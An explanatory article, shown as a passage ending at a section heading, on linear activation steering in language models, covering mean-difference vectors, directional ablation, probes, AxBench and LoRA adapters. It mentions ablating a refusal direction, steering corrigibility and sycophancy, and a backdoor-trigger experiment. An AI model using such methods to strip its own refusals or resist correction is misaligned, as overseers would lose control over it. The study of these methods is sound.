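# Switching a learned behaviour on and off by linear steering of activations, and how reliably this works on new inputs

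## What is steering along a direction?

Steering changes a neural network's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or changing its input. A network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. Steering alters one or more of those lists. In its simplest form, an experimenter prepares another list of the same length, called the steering vector, and adds it to the network's own numbers on every run. If the vector is good, the output changes in one particular respect. For example, a chatbot might flatter its user more, or refuse a request it would otherwise have granted.

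Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, gave an early demonstration of steering on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They recorded the model's intermediate numbers on the word "weddings", subtracted those from a blank prompt, and added the difference to the model's intermediate numbers on other prompts. When they added it at the best point in the network, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

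Steering a behaviour that a model learned in training, such as refusing dangerous requests, is harder than steering it towards a topic such as weddings. Can one vector switch such a behaviour on and off, and does it still work on new inputs?

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a few dozen layers, which are blocks of arithmetic applied one after another. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. This list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and several thousand in many later models. We can picture the activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

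Most of the models in steering research are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and transformers happen to suit steering well. Their layers do not overwrite the activation they receive; they add to it. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a fixed embedding for that token and picks up one contribution after another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage through one layer in two steps:

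x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formulas leave out a rescaling step. Applying the formulas layer after layer shows that the residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the components up to that depth have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A steering vector adds one more term to this sum, and the later layers process it along with the rest.

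Steering uses directions because changing a single number in the activations is a poor way to control a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction, spread over thousands of them.

### Adding a direction and removing it

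The dot product of two vectors, h·v, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When v is a unit vector (length 1), h·v is the projection of h onto v, which measures how far h extends along v. A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter.

Let h be an activation and v a unit vector. Additive steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, can be positive or negative. Directional ablation takes out whatever component h has along v:

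h′ = h − (h·v)v

For a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and h = (1, 2). The projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Adding 2v gives (2.2, 3.6), which has a projection of 4.2. Ablation subtracts 2.2v and gives (−0.32, 0.24), which has a projection of 0. Neither operation changes the component perpendicular to v, so the projection onto (0.8, −0.6) stays at −0.4 in both cases.

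A second activation brings out how the two differ. The point (−1, −0.5) has a projection of −1 on v. Adding 2v moves it to 1, just as it moved the first point from 2.2 to 4.2, so the gap of 3.2 between the points survives. Ablation sends both to 0 and the gap is gone. (For the second point, "removing" the component actually means moving forward along v.)

Addition thus shifts the activation by the same amount, whatever its starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limitations of additive steering, because the formula ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. The steering strength therefore does not fully determine the output. Ablation instead sets the activation's component along the direction to zero for every input. Its strength cannot be adjusted, and an ordinary, harmless input would not necessarily have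 produced a component of zero.

The formulas also don't specify where to intervene. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer, for all tokens, but ablate at every layer, which prevents later layers from writing the component back into the stream. If v does not have length 1, the ablation formula must divide by the square of v's length.

### What counts as a learned behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers that define its arithmetic. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input, while the activations change from one input to the next. Developers first train a language model to predict very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes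 the original weights and trains only a small, low-rank addition to them. The addition's rank is the number of independent directions it uses.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is a way to adapt a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. Steering is also easy to undo, since stopping the addition restores the original model.

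A learned behaviour here is a measurable tendency that a model acquired in training. Refusal is the standard example. Developers fine-tune chat models to carry out harmless requests and decline harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this string matching does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, they also use a second model to judge its safety.

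Other studies use multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the behaviour and the other does not. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) define a model's propensity as the logit of the option that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other option. A logit is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. This measure can detect shifts too small to change the chosen answer. Steering can therefore succeed on such a test by changing the odds between "A" and "B", without necessarily changing what the model writes when it answers freely.

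### From word vectors to steering vectors

The idea that directions carry meaning became popular with word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single difference vector can represent gender across many word pairs. Doubts about whether such directions work beyond their first test set date from the same period. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in reported tests but fewer than 30% in a larger and more varied collection, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

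By 2016, researchers working on image generators could also make generated faces smile by shifting a model's internal variables along a particular line. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text model that tracked sentiment, and fixing its value made the generated text positive or negative. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model, but their method needed a separate numerical optimisation for each vector.

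The methods now in common use date from 2023. In June of that year, Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to tell true answers from false ones in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. They trained one probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. They then shifted the activations towards the "true" side while the model wrote its answer, but only in the heads where the probes worked best. The same technique raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. It also made the model less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehood by declining to comment, so they had to tune the strength of the shift to balance truthfulness and helpfulness.

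Turner and colleagues published Activation Addition, the method used in the wedding experiment, in August. It needs only one pair of prompts. Adding a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" led the model to continue the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of devotion.

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading a model's representations and controlling them. Their methods included both adding and removing a direction. They suspected that using a fixed vector was a limitation, because it pushes every input the same way. Computing a new vector for each input from two contrasting prompts gave much stronger control but took more computation.

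In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They judged the single-pair method unreliable across behaviours and prompts, so they used hundreds of contrast pairs. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a multiplier of 2 led Llama 2 to applaud a plan to eat only dessert. When the vector was subtracted, the model warned about sugar and fat.

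The study covered seven behaviours, and its results already varied between them. For corrigibility, a model's readiness to let people modify it, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the answer matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability instead of raising it.

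Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because they use different units. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the mean difference by the strength, so a strength of 1 adds the average gap between the activations for the two kinds of answer. Li and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

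All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people had meant at least three things by it. The geometric reading is that the differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all lie along one line. The measurement reading is that a linear probe can detect the concept. The intervention reading is that adding a vector changes the concept without affecting others.

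They then proved connections between the three for the last step of a language model, which scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of the context's activation, λ, with the word's vector, γ. If γ(queen) − γ(king) is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man), and likewise for other such pairs, the shared direction serves as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to its dot product with λ. A corresponding vector in the space of context activations works for steering. Adding it to λ makes the female word more likely relative to the male one and has no effect on the choice between, say, English and French.

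The probing vector and the steering vector can differ in ordinary coordinates. Stretching all the activations in some direction and shrinking the word vectors to compensate leaves every dot product between the two, and so every output, unchanged, but it changes the angles between concepts. Training therefore does not determine which geometry is right. Park and colleagues chose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and proved that the probing and steering vectors coincide there. Their experiments on LLaMA-2 supported this choice for a range of concepts. However, as Lee and colleagues stress, the proofs cover only the final layer. Experimenters tend to get the best steering from the middle layers.

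The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weaker version, that networks represent some features as directions, is safe but nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. Steering does not require the full hypothesis. According to Ostermann and colleagues, it only needs approximate linear structure to be common and stable enough for an intervention to have a predictable effect.

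Judging a steering experiment requires separating three claims: that a concept can be read from a direction in the activations, that pushing the activations along that direction changes behaviour, and that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others.

Reading a feature from activations is the easiest to establish, but much depends on looking for the right feature. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello did poorly at telling black discs from white (62–75% accuracy), but the same kind of probe reached 99% when telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

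A direction that detects a concept well may still steer it poorly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions in three models, with the mean difference at one end and a direction designed for detection at the other. They compared the directions' steering effects when each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

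This is because a good detector gives little weight to dimensions in which examples vary a lot for other reasons, and may rely on features that merely accompany the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, a probe for French could also pick up maleness if the French texts in the sample were mostly about men. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

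It is even harder to show that the model itself uses a direction. Successful steering proves that later layers respond to the vector, but not that they rely on it in a normal run. Zou and colleagues recommend also removing the component to see whether the behaviour disappears, then restoring it to see whether the behaviour returns. Even a direction that passes these tests may be only part of how the model produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which a model may encode across many layers and components, including structures that nobody has found yet.

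### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the inputs used to make the steering vector, and out-of-distribution if it does not. In a standard in-distribution test, the experimenter makes the vector from part of one dataset and steers the model on the rest. The test questions are new, but they have the same format and source.

Real use departs from this in several ways. The mildest is rewording the same question, and changing the instructions is a larger departure. Tan and colleagues made vectors under an ordinary prompt, then applied them after inserting text that told the model to show or suppress the behaviour. They put this text in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In some runs, the message and the system prompt contradicted each other. Such cases matter because people will mostly want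 steering where the model's existing instructions and habits favour the opposite behaviour.

The task can also change. Panickssery and colleagues made their vectors from one-letter answers and found that the vectors also changed free-form replies, whereas fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice sycophancy questions did not carry over to free-form replies. The range of inputs can change too. Li and colleagues made their truthfulness vectors from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The vectors also improved results on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions, but by less.

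The last shift is to a different model. A fine-tuned version of the original model has activations with the same number of dimensions, so one can at least add the old vector to them. A model from another family may have a different number of dimensions, and its coordinates have no fixed relation to the original's, so the vector must be mapped into the new model's activation space before anyone can try it.

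## How is the direction for a behaviour found?

Most steering vectors are mean differences in activations. To make one, researchers must choose which texts to compare, which token and layer to take activations from, and how strongly to apply the vector. Small changes in these choices can determine whether steering works at all.

### The mean-difference recipe

Tan and colleagues use a typical version of this method. Like Panickssery and colleagues, they make each contrast pair by writing a multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter A and once by the letter B. Most of their 40 datasets have 1,000 questions. They use 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% for validation and 50% for the final test.

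Next they run the model on both versions of each question and record the residual stream at one layer, at the token of the answer letter. The two versions are identical up to that token, so most of what the question contributes to the activation cancels in the subtraction. The steering vector is the average difference over the N training pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Here a(x, y₊) is the activation when question x ends in the letter for the behaviour, and a(x, y₋) is the activation when it ends in the other letter.

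Researchers use the validation questions to choose which layer to steer. Tan and colleagues made a vector at every layer, steered with each one, and kept the layer that worked best, which was layer 13 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer hardly differed between datasets, so they used one layer per model. Researchers who need a single steering strength can choose it on the validation questions too. A search over 22 layers and 5 strengths tries 110 combinations, and a few will do well on a small set of questions by luck. Researchers therefore have to calculate the final score on questions not used in the search.

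The answer letters also need care. Suppose that the activation at the answer token is the sum of a part b, which depends on whether the answer shows the behaviour, and a part ℓ, which depends on the letter. If the behaviour always sits under A, every difference equals

(b₊ − b₋) + (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

and so does the average. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to answer "A" to anything, and a test with the same layout would count that as success. If half the pairs put the behaviour under B, the letter term changes sign in that half and cancels, leaving b₊ − b₋. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters for this reason, and did the same with "Yes" and "No". The cancellation is only as good as the assumption that the two parts simply add up. Even with balanced letters, they found that on many datasets the models were easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

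### Choosing the token

A free-form reply has no single answer token from which to take activations. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared three alternatives on five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They made contrast pairs by having the model answer each prompt under two system prompts, one asking for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They then averaged the activations over the whole reply, took them from its last token, or took them from the last token before the reply began.

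The choice of which activations to use for finding the direction made a large difference. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the best layer reached a behaviour score of 0.98 (out of 1) with the averaged activations and 0.97 with the token before the reply, but 0.39 with the last token. For survival instinct in Qwen3.5-9B, the token before the reply gave 0.99 and the other two gave less than 0.5. Averaging, the most common choice, barely improved on the unsteered model for that behaviour.

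Even neighbouring tokens can give very different vectors. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. Their positive prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage, and their negative prompts lacked it. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. Vectors from the first of these tokens successfully steered the model towards about 75% of the fears, while vectors from each of the other three worked for only 9% to 12%. For moods, the third token worked best, at 99%.

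At each layer, they read whichever of the four tokens attended most to the added instruction, instead of always reading the same token. With the token used in earlier work, 49.3% of concepts could be steered, and this change raised the share to 78.2%. It rose to about 95% when they also labelled each training example by its amount of attention to the instruction, instead of by 1 or 0, and steered only at layers where that attention was significantly above chance. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept.

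### What the other methods optimise

The mean difference is a plain average, with nothing to optimise. Other methods search for the direction that does best by some criterion, and the criteria differ in how closely they relate to the model's output. (Researchers can also change what they compare, for example by subtracting a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version.)

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It uses no labels, so it finds the behaviour's direction only if the behaviour is the largest source of variation. Zou and colleagues applied it to differences between pairs of activations instead of to the activations themselves. A component v and its opposite −v capture the same variation, so someone has to decide which one points towards more of the behaviour. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language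 Models* (2026) picks the sign for which projections onto the vector correlate positively with the labels.

A probe takes the dot product of an activation with a weight vector w and turns the result into a probability that the behaviour is present. Training adjusts w until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and w is then also used as the steering vector.

Unlike the previous two methods, gradient descent can take account of what the later layers do with the vector. The experimenter adds a trial vector to the activations, measures the probability the model assigns to example replies that show the behaviour, and changes the vector in small steps to raise that probability. The model's weights stay fixed.

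*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, uses the same kind of training to learn an edit that depends on the input. Its main version replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

For an activation h with d entries, R and W are r × d matrices and b is a list of r numbers, where r is the rank of the edit. The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and the edit can change h only along these r directions. Rh gives the current coordinates of h along them, and Wh + b gives the new coordinates, as learned in training. The formula replaces the current coordinates with the new ones and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

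At rank 1, R is a single unit vector v, and the formula includes both basic steering operations. Setting W = vᵀ and b = α gives additive steering, h + αv, and setting W and b to zero gives directional ablation, h − (h·v)v. Training can also find edits that push some inputs further than others. In the original experiments, the method learned 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), it still needs at least twice as many as a plain steering vector, and rank 4 is often sufficient.

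A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text, without targeting any particular behaviour. It learns them so that a sum of a few directions approximately reproduces any given activation. Another language model then usually writes a short description of each direction, and the experimenter looks for one that fits the behaviour to be steered. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is correct or that a direction affects the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a control in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

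The Recursive Feature Machine looks for a direction with the help of a nonlinear classifier. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, first fit a function f that predicts an activation's label from its similarity to labelled examples. They then measure how steeply f rises or falls around each of the n training activations, using its gradient ∇f, and combine the results in a matrix:

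M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. The next round uses M to measure similarity, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and the two steps repeat several times. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction with the largest average squared slope. Beaglehole and colleagues compute one such vector per layer and add them all at once. They needed as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. They steered models towards other human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and combined concepts by adding their vectors.

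*Science* published the work in 2026, as MIT News reported. In that version, vectors for a concept carried over from one human language to another, and newer and larger models were easier to steer, a result that UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* also highlights. The comparison between models calls for some caution because it used the 512 concepts on which Davarmanesh and colleagues later raised the success rate from 49.3% to about 95% without changing the model. A low rate may therefore reflect the choice of token more than the model.

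### Why the best classifier can steer badly

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a two-dimensional example to show that a direction that can detect a feature well may steer it poorly because other features overlap with it.

Suppose a true statement contributes (1, 0) to the activation and a false one contributes (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, contributes (2, 2) when it is present and (−2, −2) when it is absent. This gives four possible activations:

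| | Second feature present | Second feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis. It classifies badly, though, because the false statement at (1, 2) lies further along that axis than the true statement at (−1, −2). The direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the second feature, classifies much better because its dot product is 1 with both true activations and −1 with both false ones.

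To make the false statement at (1, 2) look true, we can add the mean difference. This gives (3, 2), the activation of a true statement with the second feature unchanged. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the classifier's score from −1 to 1, but it gives (2, 1), which is not the activation of any real statement. This step moves the first coordinate by 1 instead of 2 and halves the second feature. If the later layers respond to the first coordinate, the step has half the intended effect. Stretching it to the same length as the mean difference moves the first coordinate by only about 1.4 and distorts the second feature further.

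Only experiments can show whether later layers do respond this way. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from statements about which country a city is in, then used them to steer models that were labelling statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it made the model call false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the probe direction 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Overall, the mean difference beat the alternatives in seven of eight conditions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the mean difference from the city statements scored only slightly higher than the probe direction (0.58 against 0.55), and the probe direction was better at making the model call true statements false (0.99 against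 0.89).

One of their controls shows even more clearly that a direction can steer well but classify poorly. They computed a mean-difference direction from non-factual text that varied only in how probable its last word was. On some datasets, this direction classified truth worse than chance, yet it scored 0.70 at making LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, perhaps because probable and true statements largely coincide in the Spanish test set.

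Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found a wide gap in a different 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-70B. They had the model write a heading before every step of its work, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and read the activations at the hash marks that open each heading. Their vector points from the code headings to the reasoning headings, so adding it should discourage the model from running code. They gave all the directions the same length and tested each on 200 new maths problems:

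| Direction | Separation of headings (AUROC) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Mean difference, rescaled by the spread in each dimension | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe separated the two kinds of heading without error, but steering with its direction left the model making five times as many tool calls as steering with the mean difference. Accuracy on the maths problems was 69.5% with both. The two directions had equal length, so weaker steering cannot explain the gap in tool calls.

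### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

The methods are hard to rank because separate papers test them on different behaviours. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen of them on the same test. They took 500 concepts from the descriptions that accompany a public set of sparse autoencoders and gave each method 144 labelled training examples per concept. They steered two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each.

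The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives the most weight to the lowest mark. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

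| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Low-rank ReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Rank-one ReFT (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Principal component of pair differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
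| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

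Gradient descent produced both the worst and the best steering vectors in the table, so its success depends on what it optimises. The worst was trained only to make the example replies more probable. The best, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was trained both to detect the concept and to steer the model. During training, the steering strength depends on how strongly the vector detects the concept. In use, the experimenters add the vector at a fixed strength, like any other steering vector.

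Prompting beat all of these methods. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept and put it before the instruction. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at the earlier layer, close to prompting's 0.698. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.630. Prompting is therefore a simpler and more effective way to bring a topic into a reply. AxBench is less informative about trained behaviours such as refusal, because many of its concepts concern particular words and it gives higher scores for adding something to a reply, whereas much of the interest in steering is in removing a tendency the model already has.

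Autoencoders scored low partly because of how their features were labelled, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data both to select the features and to describe them, and autoencoder features then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. The dictionaries do contain useful steering directions, but finding them took the kind of supervision that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

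### Cheaper searches for the layer and strength

Trying every layer at several strengths takes a lot of work, especially when a person or another model has to judge the replies. In all five models that Chen and colleagues tested, the drop in tool calls levelled off between 45% and 60% of the way through the layers. Even that narrow range includes several layers to try, and the best one often differs between behaviours.

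Hundia and colleagues narrow the search using activations that they have already recorded. At each layer, they project the training activations onto that layer's mean difference and compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. A d′ of 4 means that the averages are four typical standard deviations apart. They then steer only at the layers with the highest d′. This does not contradict the poor record of probes, because d′ compares layers and every candidate is still a mean difference.

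On multiple-choice questions, a full search over 22 layers and 5 strengths took 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97%. In some cases the gap was larger. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the top three layers raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.66, while the full search reached 0.80. Each test set had only 50 questions, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 0.02.

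The shortcut also worked for free-form replies, as long as the vector came from suitable tokens. With activations averaged over the reply, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the possible improvement, and the top three achieved all of it. With only the last token of the reply, the top layer achieved 33%. An earlier shortcut by Billa (2026) predicts the best layer from the words that the model's intermediate activations already favour. Hundia and colleagues point out that Billa's method needs a single correct answer token, which behaviours such as sycophancy do not have.

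None of this determines how strongly to steer, and Hundia and colleagues still tried five strengths at every layer they kept. In free-form tests, they accepted a strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies remained fluent, because strong steering often produces gibberish, which a judge can mistake for successful hallucination. Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to shorten the search over strengths, but they did not try to reduce the search over layers.

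## Why can a trained behaviour lie along one direction?

A single vector can sometimes reproduce the effect of fine-tuning on a model's behaviour, even though fine-tuning can change billions of weights. Researchers have compared a fine-tuned model's activations with the original's and found that training had in effect added nearly the same vector to the activations on every input. Simple algebra shows how this can happen, but it is less certain why one vector is enough to produce a complex behaviour. The leading explanation is that the model could already produce the behaviour before fine-tuning.

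### From a weight change to a steering vector

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The smallest change that LoRA can make to W has rank one. It adds the matrix baᵀ, where a and b are vectors that training adjusts. The output becomes

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

The change in the output always lies along b. The input affects only the number a·x, which sets how far the output moves along b and which way.

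If a·x is about 3 on every input, the fine-tuned layer adds roughly the constant vector 3b, which is additive steering. If a·x is 3 on some inputs and 0 on others, the weight change acts as a conditional switch, adding 3b only on the first group. For example, with the inputs (3, 1) and (3, −2), a = (1, 0) gives a·x = 3 for both, while a = (0, 1) gives 1 and −2, which shifts the layer's outputs in opposite directions along b. When a layer's inputs share a large component, as these two share their first coordinate, training can make a·x nearly constant by aligning a with that component.

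A change of rank r is the sum of r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one of LoRA's two matrices as holding the vectors a, which detect patterns in the input, and the other as holding the vectors b, which are steering directions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that an adapter (the trained addition to the weights) may add a constant vector along a direction that the model already uses for a character trait, in which case fine-tuning and steering are the same operation.

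The algebra carries over exactly only if the matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream. Most fine-tuning changes many matrices, some followed by nonlinear steps, so the overall effect could still differ for every input. Low rank doesn't guarantee a constant vector either. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) studies rank-one adapters in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on another model's written reasoning. The adapters recovered 73–90% of what full fine-tuning gained on three reasoning benchmarks. Each adapter has a single number a·x for each token, and individual adapters responded to recognisable concepts, much as neurons do, so they behaved more like switches than constant vectors.

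### Adapters that turned out to be steering vectors

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found several adapters that did behave like steering vectors. Out-of-context reasoning means that a fine-tuned model applies what its training examples imply to questions of a quite different kind. They studied it in Gemma 3 12B with four tasks:

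- Risky or safe behaviour: the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without any labels. The test is whether it can then describe its own attitude to risk.
- Risk backdoor: the model learns to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.
- Locations: the model learns distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The test is whether it can name the city and answer questions about it.
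- Functions: the model learns inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name. The test is whether it can describe the function in words and code.

An adapter on one layer often did as well as or better than adapters on all layers. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. On Functions and Locations, adapters on all layers almost completely failed the test, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

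Wang and colleagues then subtracted the layer's output without the adapter from its output with the adapter, for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about naval history. This gave 40 vectors, and they computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs. In the three tasks without a backdoor, its absolute value was almost always close to 1, meaning the two vectors lay along nearly the same line. The adapters had rank 64 and could have used up to 64 independent directions, but after training they used practically one.

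This comparison ignores the vectors' lengths and signs, so it shows that they lie along the same line but not that their strength is constant. For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector. They extracted the vector from the adapter's outputs, either by averaging them or by taking their first principal component, and matched its length to the adapter's average output. On the Functions task, the extracted vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably and to a smaller degree than the adapter did. A constant vector therefore accounted for most, but not all, of what the adapter had learned.

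Some of the vectors could also be interpreted by checking which words each one made more likely. For a model trained to be safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the top results were fragments with no apparent meaning.

Vectors trained directly, without an adapter, did as well as LoRA or better on the three tasks without a backdoor. For Functions and Locations, however, the experimenters added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. They therefore determined when the vector applied, and it only had to supply the name's meaning.

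Subtracting the activation for "City 12345" from the activation for "London" gives a vector that steers well in early layers. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference, and training runs that differed only in their random starting point also produced quite dissimilar vectors.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

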